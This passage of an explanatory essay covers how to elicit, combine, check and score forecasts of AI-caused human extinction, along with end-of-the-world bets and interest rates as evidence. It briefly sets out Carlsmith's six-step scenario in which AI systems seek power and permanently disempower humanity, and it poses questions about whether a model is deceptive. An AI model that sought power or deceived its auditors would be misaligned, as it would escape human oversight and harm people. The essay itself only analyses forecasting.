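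Even for ordinary medical questions, experts have trouble with the usual formats. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes work with doctors who treat oesophageal cancer. When they marked several probabilities on one line, they seemed to space the marks to look neat. They were then asked to imagine 100 patients with certain characteristics, but could not picture that many because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. Lotteries were no easier, because some of the situations they represented were too rare or unethical to imagine. A forecaster asked to picture 10,000 Earths, or a machine that might kill everyone, has more severe versions of the same difficulties.

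Another option is to ask for a frequency, such as "1 in 1,000". *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies for probabilities below 1%, where percentages need decimals. It also notes that people generally see a 5% chance as less risky than a 1 in 20 chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect when it surveyed the public. In the first survey, 912 college graduates gave percentages, and their median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, including a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median answer for extinction was 1 in 15 million.

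The second estimate is 750,000 times lower than the first. With eight billion people alive, the first implies 400 million expected deaths and the second about 530. Extinction is 15,000 times as likely as the lightning death in the example under the first estimate, and 50 times less likely under the second. Respondents are unlikely to have had a settled credence that either format simply recorded.

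The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we don't know how much of the effect came from each. People may have learned from the lightning figure what a small probability looks like, or they may have taken it as a hint that the right answer was a very large X. Separating the effect of the fill-in-the-blank format from that of the examples would take four groups, with and without examples in each format.

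The result also doesn't show which answer is too high or too low. Karger says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's own figures might be above or below the truth. In a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute recalled that people were generally surprised by the size of the effect. The employee suspected that it was smaller among tournament participants, because most of the experts had already thought through their views and superforecasters are used to using both percentages and odds.

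That is plausible, but the experts had anchors of their own. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them exactly 5%. An expert who ended up near 5% may have been persuaded by the reasoning behind those estimates or just reluctant to stray far from them.

Errors near zero also tend to push estimates up. Someone whose credence is 0.1% can err downward by at most 0.1 percentage points, but upward by almost 100. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* calls this an end-of-scale effect and cites evidence that people's avoidance of extreme probabilities can carry over into combined forecasts. If 95 people answer 0.1% and five misread the question and answer 50%, the mean is 2.6%, nearly all of it from the five mistakes.

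No single format avoids all of these problems, so a reasonable compromise is to let people type any number and show it to them in other forms before they confirm it. A respondent who types 5% would see "1 in 20" and "50,000 in a million" next to the figure for lightning, about 3 in a million. Using the same denominator for both helps because people easily mix up which of "1 in 300,000" and "1 in 15 million" is larger. If the respondent changes her answer, the organizer should keep both numbers, since the size of the change indicates how firmly she held the first one.

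### Paying for careful answers

Working out a very small probability takes effort, and people may not bother without a reward. In *Improving Low-Probability Judgments* (2025), Atanasov and colleagues studied how different scoring rules affect judgments about unlikely events. One of these rules, proxy scoring, compares a forecast with an average of other people's forecasts. Lehmann reports that people were significantly more accurate under proxy scoring than when the researchers simply asked for their beliefs. Proxy scoring also worked about as well as the Brier score.

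This is encouraging for extinction questions, because proxy scoring needs no outcome. But matching the Brier score is a modest achievement when probabilities are this low. An error of ten percentage points worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score by 0.01, but a tenfold exaggeration from 0.1% to 1% worsens it by only 0.009², or 0.000081. With $100 at stake for each point of Brier score, the exaggeration costs her less than a cent. The log score is more sensitive. It penalizes the tenfold exaggeration about a quarter as much as reporting 30% instead of 20%, while the Brier score penalizes it only about 1/123 as much.

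Under the Brier score, forecasters have little financial reason to work out whether the risk is 0.1% or 1%. Lehmann suggests that people may answer differently simply because someone will hold them accountable, which could explain why scoring still helps. Applying the result to extinction is also an extrapolation, because Atanasov and colleagues could measure accuracy only on events whose right answer they could find out.

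### Combining the answers

Suppose five people answer the final version of the question, and their forecasts are 0.01%, 0.1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The mean is 15.0% and the median is 5%. A third option is the geometric mean of odds. The organizer converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability:

(0.0001 × 0.001 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0167, or a probability of 1.6%

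The three methods differ by a factor of nine on identical data. Changing one forecast at a time shows what each of them ignores.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 15.0% | 5% | 1.6% |
| Lowest falls from 0.01% to 0.0001% | 15.0% | 5% | 0.7% |
| Highest rises from 50% to 90% | 23.0% | 5% | 2.5% |

The mean hides differences among people who think the risk is tiny. The two lowest forecasters together contribute 0.02 percentage points, and the rounded result would be the same if both had said zero. The median doesn't reflect how far forecasts are from the middle. This limits the effect of answers from people who misread the question, but the median would still be 5% if the two highest forecasters had said 6%. The geometric mean of odds reduces the influence of high forecasts, because one very low forecast can outweigh several high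 ones. A single answer of 0% makes the result zero. Seven people in the 2022 tournament gave exactly 0% for extinction from AI, so anyone using this method on such data has to drop those answers or replace them with a small number, and the choice of number affects the result.

One advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that the organizer gets the same answer whether she combines the forecasts before or after news that multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. Suppose all five people learn of a test result that multiplies their odds by four. The combined odds also rise fourfold, which takes the group from 1.6% to 6.3%. With the arithmetic mean, the order matters. The average of the five updated forecasts is 30%, but if she updates the original average of 15.0% herself, she gets 41%.

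For a decision based on expected losses, she has more reason to use the mean than the median if she thinks one of the five forecasters has the right probability but has no idea which. A one-in-five chance that the risk is 50% makes the overall risk at least 10%, however low the other four forecasts are. If she suspects that the 50% came from a misread question, she has reason to prefer the median. Either way, she should publish all five forecasts, because nobody can recover them from a single combined figure.

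Some analysts also push the combined forecast away from 50%, to correct for people's reluctance to give extreme answers. A common method raises the odds to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.5, the mean of 15.0% becomes 6.9%, and with a power of 2 it becomes 3.0%. On ordinary questions, analysts can choose the power that would have made past forecasts most accurate. No forecast of human extinction has come true, so they would have to use a power fitted to forecasts of other events, such as elections and wars.

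## Testing whether a forecaster's answers are consistent

An organizer can check a person's forecast about extinction by 2100 against their other answers. This requires neither a known outcome nor other forecasters, because if the answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong.

### Answers that constrain each other

A forecaster's answers to many groups of questions must satisfy a rule of probability to be consistent. The table gives examples about AI, each with answers that break the rule.

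| Check | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation | The two add up to 100% | Extinction 2%, survival 90% |
| A part and its whole | The narrower claim is no more likely than the wider one | Extinction 2%, death of over 95% of people 1% |
| Nested dates | A later deadline never lowers the probability | Catastrophe by 2050 3%, by 2100 2% |
| Joint and conditional claims | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | Rapid progress 40%, catastrophe given rapid progress 10%, both 8% |
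| Overall and conditional claims | The overall figure is a weighted average of the conditional ones | Catastrophe 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid, 12% overall |

Answers that pass a consistency test can still imply a probability the forecaster has not considered. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid and 5% overall, and thinks these are the only two possibilities. Her answers imply a 37.5% chance of rapid progress, and the organizer can ask whether she believes that.

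The organizer should run these tests on each forecaster's answers, because the group's medians can be inconsistent even when every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three forecasters divide 100% among three outcomes, giving 60/30/10, 30/10/60 and 10/60/30. The median for every outcome is 30%, so the medians add up to only 90%.

### Bets that are certain to lose

Metaculus forecasts once gave a 2% chance that humans would go extinct by 2100 and a 1% chance that more than 95% of them would be killed by then. Suppose one person gave both forecasts and would trade at those prices. A trader could sell her a ticket that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct for 2 cents, and buy from her a ticket that pays $1 if more than 95% of people die for 1 cent, which would put him a cent ahead before anything happens.

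| By 2100 | He pays on the extinction ticket | He collects on the other ticket | His total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity goes extinct | $1 | $1 | 1 cent |
| Over 95% die, but some people survive | Nothing | $1 | $1.01 |
| Neither happens | Nothing | Nothing | 1 cent |

She loses in every row. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that a trader can find one if and only if no probability distribution fits all of a person's answers. The argument works even if the tickets are never settled, because the table covers every possible outcome and the prices are already inconsistent.

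Metaculus's definition of near-extinction probably doesn't explain the conflict between the two numbers. It required the population to fall by at least 10% within five years and 95% within 25, but humanity could hardly die out by 2100 without such a fall. If a population of eight billion never fell by more than 95% in any 25 years, at least a million people would be alive after 75 years. The conflict may instead arise because different people answered the two questions, in which case perhaps no individual forecaster was inconsistent.

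### Measuring the size of a contradiction

Most people's answers conflict slightly, so researchers measure by how much. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used a separate measure for each check. For a claim and its negation, they measured how far the sum of the two answers was from 100%. For conditional claims, they used Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A), and took the square root of the difference between the two products.

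Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, objected that the negation measure treats answers of 50% and 60% the same as answers of 89% and 1%. Both pairs miss 100% by ten points, but an error near 0% or 100% can be much more serious. They instead calculated how much a trader could be sure of winning in a market whose payments follow the log score. If p is the answer for a claim and q the answer for its negation, his guaranteed profit is

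−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The profit is about 0.010 for answers of 50% and 60%, and 0.057 for answers of 89% and 1%. Paleka and colleagues counted a set of answers as failing if the profit reached 0.01. They also used a "frequentist" measure, which compares the size of a contradiction with the random error expected from a forecaster who estimates probabilities by running many simulations.

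Even the log-based measure is lenient about extinction forecasts. The Metaculus pair gives a guaranteed profit of about 0.0017, so it would pass. With near-extinction at 1%, the extinction forecast would have to reach almost 4% for the pair to fail. An organizer who studies very small probabilities needs a stricter threshold, or could use the ratio of the two forecasts instead.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure a whole set of answers at once. The trader may bet for or against any claim, with stakes that total at most $1, and he chooses the stakes that give him the best worst-case result:

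guaranteed profit = max over stakes b of [min over outcomes j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)]

Here pᵢ is the forecaster's probability for claim i, bᵢ is the bettor's stake on it (negative if he bets against it), and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if the claim is true in outcome j and 0 if false. The result equals the smallest change that would make the answers consistent, where the size of a change is the largest move in any single answer. In the Metaculus case, the bettor stakes 50 cents on each claim and is sure to win half a cent. Moving each forecast by half a percentage point, to 1.5%, would remove the contradiction.

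### AI systems as forecasters

Researchers have used these measures mainly on AI systems, which can answer thousands of related questions in separate sessions without remembering their earlier answers. Early language models did badly on them. Fluri and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities for a claim and its negation summed to less than 80% or more than 120% in 11% of cases, and that 59% of its answers strongly violated Bayes' rule. In 2024, o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, failed 58% of the negation checks that Paleka and colleagues built from questions on forecasting sites.

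AI systems have since become much better forecasters. They have matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, and Metaculus has found similar progress by comparing a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The bot team trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 0.26 points in summer 2026 (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The summer 2026 gap was far from statistically significant, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

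These results come from questions that resolve soon. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds, such as conditional questions. A model asked about extinction may also just be repeating human estimates, as Kauk's study suggested. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, raise this concern even about ordinary questions from forecasting sites.

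AI forecasters have become more accurate without becoming fully consistent. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that they "now understand probabilities add to 100%", and *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent consistency for most models across the possible outcomes of a single event. But when Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, asked a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 about events and their negations separately, the sum of the two probabilities typically differed from 100% by about 22 percentage points (the root-mean-square error).

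How the questions are asked may explain much of the difference. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, with each question in its own session. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the most consistent model, GPT-OSS-120B, to 20 cents for the least. Asking GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions together almost eliminated its inconsistency. Adding an irrelevant remark to the separate questions, such as that the user had drunk coffee that morning, usually increased the inconsistency. An organizer should therefore spread related questions out when testing a forecaster, but ask them together to get usable numbers.

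Andrews and Sarkar also asked for forecasts of returns 2, 5 and 10 years ahead, which nobody could yet score. The guaranteed profit from betting against GPT-OSS-120B's answers was 0.7 to 0.8 cents for all three, more than three times as high as for next-day returns. Because the test doesn't depend on outcomes, it works equally well for forecasts about 2100.

### Consistency and accuracy

A consistency test would be more useful if it also showed who forecasts accurately. Paleka and colleagues compared the inconsistency of various AI forecasters with their Brier scores on resolved questions. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. These are some of the correlations when inconsistency is measured by the trader's guaranteed profit.

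| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and conditional claims | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| A claim and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" compared with A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

With the frequentist measure, the combined correlations were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66. The conditional check may be more informative because passing it requires understanding how events are related, whereas a forecaster can pass the negation check just by subtracting from 100%.

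Some of the correlation exists because more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a general exam unrelated to forecasting had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores. The trader's combined profit correlated only slightly more strongly with those scores. In Andrews and Sarkar's study, the rank correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was 0.91, but all the questions were about stock returns. Nobody has measured the relationship for forecasts that take decades to resolve.

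Paleka and colleagues tested whether making a model more consistent would also make its forecasts more accurate. They asked it related questions and adjusted its answers until a trader could no longer profit from them. The model became more consistent on the checks they used for the adjustment, but not reliably on others, and its accuracy did not reliably improve. Training for accuracy does seem to improve consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites an experiment in which rewarding a model for accurate forecasts also made it more consistent, although the researchers had not aimed for that.

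A contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong. The Metaculus forecasts would become consistent if both were 1%, both were 2%, or extinction were 0.5% and near-extinction 1%. Moving both to 1.5% would improve their total Brier score whatever happened, by the same reasoning as Joyce's argument. But if the right answers were 0.5% and 1%, that change would make the near-extinction forecast worse. The improvement in the total score would also be only 0.00005 unless most people die and some survive.

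Yuan and colleagues trained a model to read a forecaster's explanations for a group of related questions and then revise the probabilities. This cut consistency violations by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the explanations, the score improved by only 2.7%. Moving the answers to the nearest consistent set removed every violation but improved the score by just 2.8%. For claims about extinction, this suggests that an organizer should show a forecaster her conflicting answers and ask her to reconsider the arguments, instead of correcting the numbers for her.

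### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

A forecaster can also check the probability they gave an outcome against the probabilities they give the steps leading to it. For example, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) divided the path to a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
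|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand power | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This leads to the permanent disempowerment of humanity | 40% |
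| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of Carlsmith's probabilities for the steps is about 5%. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The steps make it easier to see why people disagree. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who reviewed the report, gave an 85% chance that such systems would be feasible by 2070. He gave 95% to a claim like the third step, and 95% to catastrophe if both were true. His total is 77%, about 15 times Carlsmith's original figure. Their different timing estimates account for a factor of only 1.3, so evidence about timing would do little to narrow the gap between their totals.

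Multiplying the probabilities of individual steps can also give a misleading total. Suppose a forecaster thinks controlling advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of three steps toward catastrophe has an 80% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 20% chance. Each step on its own then has a 50% chance, and multiplying those figures gives 12.5%. But all three steps happen in 51.2% of the hard cases and 0.8% of the easy ones, so the correct total is 26%. She would get 26% if she kept the first step at 50% but gave the second 68% and the third 76%, since each step that happens is evidence that control is hard. Carlsmith's method requires such conditional figures, but people may not adjust them enough.

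Another bias comes from reluctance to give high probabilities. Suppose six steps toward catastrophe should each get 95%, but a cautious forecaster gives each of them 80%. Multiplying the steps together then gives her 26% instead of 74%. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. The error can go the other way when the steps are unlikely. If three steps should each get 1% and she gives them 5%, her overall probability is 125 times too high.

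A forecaster's estimate can also depend on whether she divides survival or catastrophe into steps. Soares thought it more natural to list the things that must go right for humanity to survive. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* warns that Carlsmith's framing may lead people to underestimate the risk, and suggests thinking about how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If a forecaster gives 80% to each of six steps toward survival, she gets a 26% chance of survival and a 74% chance of catastrophe. The same cautious answers for Carlsmith's six steps toward catastrophe would give a 26% chance of catastrophe.

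An organizer can also check consistency by asking a forecaster for the total probability of catastrophe directly, then for the probabilities of the steps to catastrophe and of the steps to survival. The three resulting estimates of catastrophe should agree once the forecaster has allowed for routes that the steps leave out. Carlsmith, for example, excluded catastrophes in which AI gives people dangerous power, so his estimate of all existential risk from AI should be at least as high as the product of his step probabilities.

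### Consistent forecasters who disagree

A forecast can pass every check and still be inaccurate. Both forecasters below are consistent if AI progress must be either rapid or slow.

| Claim | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.1% | 50% |
| It does not | 99.9% | 50% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.02% | 40% |
| AI progress is rapid | 20% | 60% |
| Extinction by 2100 if progress is rapid | 0.4% | 70% |
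| Extinction by 2100 if progress is slow | 0.025% | 20% |

A trader can't make a sure profit from forecaster A or forecaster B alone. He could buy an extinction ticket from A for a tenth of a cent and sell it to B for 50 cents, but his profit would show only that they disagree. The same new evidence would not necessarily make them agree, because they start from such different probabilities.

Consistency checks can allow very different probabilities. Some time after the conflicting forecasts, Metaculus's forecast for extinction by 2100 was 0.3%. Its forecasts for near-extinction implied a probability of 12% based on the crowd's median, and 3.7% based on a version that gave some forecasters more weight. Both figures are consistent with the 0.3% forecast for extinction.

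A forecaster can also easily pass consistency checks without forecasting well. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks. A more sophisticated forecaster could treat one story about the future as certain, which would make all her answers consistent but many of them badly wrong. If an organizer paid for consistency alone, a forecaster could earn the full reward by giving extinction a probability of 0% and answering every related question to match.

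## Scoring rules when the outcome is distant or would end all payments

Paying for accuracy instead of consistency does not remove the temptation to answer 0%. Suppose an organizer plans to charge each forecaster her Brier score on whether AI will cause extinction by 2100. If humanity survives, a forecaster who reported q pays q². If it does not, she owes (1 − q)², but nobody is left to collect. With a credence of p in extinction, her expected loss is

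(1 − p)q²

The expected penalty is smallest when the reported probability q is 0, whatever the forecaster's actual probability p is. A forecaster who thinks extinction is 90% likely and one who puts it at 0.1% both do best by reporting zero. The log score has the same problem, because its infinite penalty for a wrong answer of 0% would also apply only after everyone is dead. Some Metaculus users have joked about answering low on extinction questions for this reason, and others suspect that they really do.

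### When the chance of settlement depends on the outcome

Extinction is the extreme case of a more common problem. Let v₁ be the probability that someone settles the question and collects the penalty if the event happens, and v₀ the probability that someone does so if it does not. The forecaster's expected loss is then

p·v₁(1 − q)² + (1 − p)·v₀·q²

and the report that minimizes it is

q = p·v₁ / (p·v₁ + (1 − p)·v₀)

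This is her probability for the event given that somebody settles the question. She still has a reason to be honest, but about a different claim from the organizer's. The table shows the best report for a forecaster whose credence is 10%.

| Question | v₁ | v₀ | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a government block an AI release this year? | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Is this model deceptive, if an auditor reliably checks one model in ten at random? | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% |
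| Will there be a catastrophe after which the organizer has a one-in-five chance of still operating? | 0.2 | 1 | 2.2% |
| Will humanity go extinct? | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Is this model deceptive, if developers could confirm deception half the time but rule it out only 5% of the time? | 0.5 | 0.05 | 53% |

The third row also applies to a forecaster who is sure to settle her account but would value money only a fifth as much after a catastrophe.

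If the organizer knows both settlement probabilities, he can undo the distortion by multiplying the penalty by five when the catastrophe happens. But the forecaster responds to her own beliefs about settlement, which he has to guess. If she thinks there is only a 5% chance that anyone will collect after a catastrophe, she will report 2.7% instead of the 10% she believes, even with the fivefold penalty. No multiplier works for extinction, because the chance of settlement is zero.

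Forecasters have an incentive to be honest as long as the two probabilities are equal, even if both are small, which is why random audits work. In Lehmann's example, an organizer asks forecasters whether ten studies will replicate but can afford to repeat only some of them. As long as every study might be chosen, each forecaster does best by reporting her true credence on all ten. An organizer could likewise ask about deception in 100 AI models and pay for a thorough investigation of ten. The ten must be chosen at random, because concentrating on suspicious models would make v₁ exceed v₀ and give forecasters reason to exaggerate. The investigation must also be about as good at clearing a harmless model as at exposing a deceptive one, and the last row of the table suggests that this condition is harder to meet.

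Delay alone causes no distortion, because it reduces both possible penalties in the same proportion, but it does weaken the incentive. At an interest rate of 3% above inflation, a $100 penalty due in 2100 is worth about $11 in 2026, so the organizer would have to raise the penalties ninefold to compensate. The organizer would also need a fund that outlives the forecaster and is as likely to survive a catastrophe as an uneventful century.

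### Bets paid in advance

A bet on extinction can avoid the problem of collecting afterwards if the sceptic pays first. He gives the believer X now, and she repays a larger sum Y on an agreed date if the world still exists. Let d be the value to her today of a dollar on that date, provided she is alive to use it. The bet gains her X and costs her (1 − p)dY in expectation, so she should accept if

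p ≥ 1 − X/(Yd)

The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet in January 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that AI is likely to kill everyone. According to Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan paid $100 and will receive $200, adjusted for inflation, unless "nonaligned AI" ends the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface, even if AI permanently rules over them. He also formally wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world, although he could not collect.

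How confident Yudkowsky had to be for the bet to make financial sense depends heavily on his discount rate.

| Annual discount rate, after inflation | Lowest credence at which the believer should accept |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

Caplan described the bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could have doubled his money without betting. Caplan also had a perfect record in public bets, and the formula leaves out Yudkowsky's hope, stated in the terms, of using this talent for winning to keep the world in existence. The bet is therefore weak evidence that Yudkowsky's credence was above any of these thresholds.

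Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI, has accepted steeper terms. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a bet in which Vasco Grilo gave PauseAI €10,000, and Colbourn is to pay €20,000 plus inflation in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs are alive. That is equivalent to about 21% annual interest. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan reports paying Colbourn $250 in return for $500 plus inflation if the world survives to 2030. At a 5% discount rate, a believer should accept either bet only if her credence is at least about 40%.

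A bet sets only a lower limit on the believer's credence and an upper limit on the sceptic's. Grilo put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million, but he would have had reason to take the bet at any credence below about 33%, given the 5% a year he expected from his investments and a 10% chance that Colbourn would not pay. An organizer could narrow the limits by varying Y to find the point at which a person changes sides, but this would work poorly for small probabilities. Raising the ten-year risk from 0.1% to 1% changes the fair repayment by about as much as adding 0.1 percentage points to the annual interest rate, and uncertainty about default alone would hide a change that small.

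Readers of Grilo's post raised an objection that applies to large probabilities too. Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid perhaps €15,000 four years later. As with the bet, he would owe nothing after the end of the world. Anyone who can get either a loan or a bet should therefore take the one with the smaller repayment, whatever probability they assign to extinction. Colbourn answered that he had no stable income and could not get a bank loan. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, but he feared that the rate would rise. He also said that his main motive was to show how seriously he took the risk.

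The sceptic also risks not being repaid, because a believer who expects the world to end in three years has little selfish reason to save for the repayment. If the sceptic demands collateral, the believer has to lock up more money than she receives, which defeats the purpose of being paid early. Prepaid bets are therefore most useful between two people who trust each other, as a public test of whether someone with an extreme view will accept a real financial cost.

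### Interest rates as evidence of expected catastrophe

Anyone who buys a long-term government bond also pays now and collects later only if there is a later. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that real interest rates should therefore rise if investors expect AI to cause extinction. They start from a standard formula in economics, the Ramsey rule:

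r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth rate, σ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to varying consumption, and ρ measures how much they discount the future, partly because they may not live to see it. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save, and people who expect to be rich would rather spend now, so both expectations reduce lending and raise interest rates. In an earlier essay, Chow and colleagues set σ at 1 and ρ at 1%. With expected growth of 2%, the real rate is then 3%. If AI raised expected growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. The actual rate on 30-year inflation-protected US bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly mistaken.

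The formula also shows that interest rates could reveal little about moderate risks. Each percentage point of annual extinction risk adds about one percentage point to ρ. A 50% chance of extinction within 30 years, spread evenly, is 2.3% a year, and that alone would push the rate above the 1.6% observed in 2022. But a 5% chance by 2100 is only 0.07% a year, which is too small to detect in a rate that also moves with public debt, retirement savings and central bank policy. Even if the theory is right, a low rate counts against the views of people like Yudkowsky and Colbourn but can't help decide between a 0.1% and a 5% chance of extinction by 2100.

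Chow and colleagues support the link between growth and interest rates with data from inflation-protected bonds in four countries and surveys of expected inflation in 89 countries. They found almost no direct evidence about extinction risk, and the closest substitute was research on individuals. When a new AIDS therapy lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show that bond prices respond to a danger that most investors have never thought about.

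Critics of the argument point out that a trader who foresees extinction faces much the same problem as the forecaster who reports zero. Suppose she is certain that AI will kill everyone in 2035 and bets that long-term bonds will lose value. She profits only if other investors come to agree with her while there is still time to spend the money. If she is wrong, she loses money and perhaps her job. Defenders reply that the danger might become obvious gradually, for example because economic growth speeds up first, and early traders could then profit. Even then, prices would reflect what investors expect other investors to believe in a few years, which may be very different from the probability of extinction.

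Interest rates are also hard to interpret because a rise could mean that investors fear AI or that they have great hopes for it. In *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi show that "doom" and "bliss", their names for extinction and unlimited abundance, affect asset prices in the same way. Money is worthless in both, so a bond buyer who expects either one will demand the same high yield.

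Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* studied 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the releases, whereas Chow and colleagues' argument would suggest a rise. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI to arrive sooner. In a simple model, the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the annual probability of an extreme outcome (doom or bliss) by 0.098 points.

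The second of these figures is hard to take literally. Thirty such reductions add up to 2.9 percentage points, so unless investors' estimates rose again between releases, they must have initially put the probability of doom or bliss at nearly 3% a year, which does not fit with a 30-year real rate of 1.6%. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. Good news about AI might enrich shareholders while buyers of safe bonds expect to become poorer and save more. It might also improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer, an explanation they credit to Kung and colleagues. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, reports that yields move in opposite directions after companies release open models, which anyone can download, and closed ones.

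Theory doesn't settle whether AI would raise or lower interest rates. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, modeled households that compete for wealth because the rich will control more of the AI labor, and found that one-year interest rates could reach 10–16%. A year later he published a different model in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% and the interest rate on safe assets falls almost to zero. In the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), he advises caution about inferring markets' expectations about AI from long-term yields.

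Interest rates have risen. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, report that estimates of the natural rate, the real rate that would prevail without temporary disturbances, have gone up by about one percentage point in the United States since 2020. They added up the changes in the three-day periods around AI releases and got a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, so news of AI releases cannot explain the rise. A Reuters columnist suggested in 2026 that long-term bond markets may be starting to respond to companies' AI spending plans. If so, they are responding to companies' need to borrow more, not to expectations about survival.

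### Telling small probabilities apart

Even if an organizer solved the settlement problem and could score an extinction forecast whatever happened, forecasters would still have only the weak incentive described earlier to distinguish 0.1% from 1%. The table extends that comparison to other reported probabilities, showing how much each would worsen the expected score of a forecaster whose credence is 0.1%.

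| Report | Added Brier score | Loss in log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000001 | infinite |
| 0.01% | 0.0000008 | 0.0014 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 10% | 0.0098 | 0.0997 |

At $100 a point, a tenfold exaggeration costs a forecaster 67 cents under the log score and less than a cent under the Brier score. Almost any outside motive outweighs a one-cent loss, such as wanting attention for her work or not wanting to look foolish in front of colleagues.

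The organizer could get the same 67 cents from the Brier score by raising the stakes to about $8,300 a point. But if the unlikely event then happened, an honest forecaster would owe nearly $8,300, compared with about $690 under the log score. The log score is therefore better for rare events that do resolve, although the organizer has to forbid answers of exactly 0% or cap the penalty.

Under either rule, even many outcomes may not show which small probability is right. With 100 unrelated questions, the chance of seeing no events is 90% if each has a true probability of 0.1%, and 37% if each has a true probability of 1%. A probability of 1% starts to look doubtful only after about 300 questions with no events, and both 0.01% and 0.1% would still fit that result.

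### Prizes for the best forecaster

So far the forecaster has cared about her expected score. Many tournaments instead give a prize to whoever finishes first, which changes what she should report. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters who put the chance of an event at 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the forecaster who believes 80% wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks is 80% likely.

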